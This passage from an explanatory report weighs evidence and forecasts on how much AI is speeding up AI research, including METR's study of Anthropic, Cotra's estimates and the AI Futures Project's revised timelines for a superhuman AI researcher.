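One answer is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But this helps only if small experiments are informative. If developers must test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and the best ones keep growing, each experiment may need as much computing power as before. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for evidence in data from four AI companies. When they measured computing power directly, AI researchers appeared largely able to make up for a shortage of it. When they instead counted how many experiments on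 the scale of the best models it could run, researchers appeared hardly able to do so. The disagreement is over which measure to use, so the data did not settle it.

More recent estimates differ just as much. In an informal poll in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company thought that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Ryan Greenblatt calculated from the same fourfold figure that progress was already 1.75 times as fast.

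*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before to work out how much more thinking was going into the research. If better methods and more computing power normally each account for half of the progress, doubling the total without extra chips means roughly tripling the part that comes from methods. If experiments matter as much as thinking, tripling that part takes nine times (3²) as much thinking. Cotra raised this to about tenfold because easy ideas would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelvefold by then. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of how much faster they work, and Cotra called her figure very uncertain.

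Like chips, work other than coding may be a bottleneck for AI laboratories, as it is for software releases. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasoned that if this other work used to take half of researchers' time, and each piece of code still needed as much of it as before, even instantaneous coding could only double their output of code. So if a laboratory's output of code grows much more than that, either AI has sped up the other work too or much of the additional code is less valuable. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

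### Superhuman researchers in 2027?

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. On 10 November 2026, the group sharply shortened its forecasts in a hurriedly written post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

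Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. They concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave a date of mid-2027. The share of tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, since most use data from the same company.

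The evidence from Anthropic is also too imprecise to sum up in a single number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

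The group has changed its mind before. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the expected date of fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous forecast, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. Because these forecasts have moved by years within a single year, they deserve wide margins of error.

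Sceptics used the same grades against the scenario. An article on the website Second Thoughts noted that the 65 percent mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the group's own estimate of how much AI sped up research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group replied in a comment that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. METR's later study estimates the same research speed-up, which the group now puts five months ahead of the scenario.

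Another sceptical article, from the University of Sydney, rejected Sam Altman's statement that the singularity had already begun. The term requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, and a company where people still set the research priorities doesn't fit that description. But this is a judgement about the present, and the article doesn't estimate when a singularity might begin.

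Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, simply extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate doesn't show that it will compound. AI could double the pace of research once, by taking over work that people used to do, even if *r* is well below 1. The pace would then fall once there was little human work left to take over, unless companies kept adding chips. If *r* is above 1 even after allowing for scarce computing power, each doubling of efficiency should take less time than the last, even without more chips. Researchers inside AI companies could check this, but Anthropic has kept most of the relevant evidence secret.
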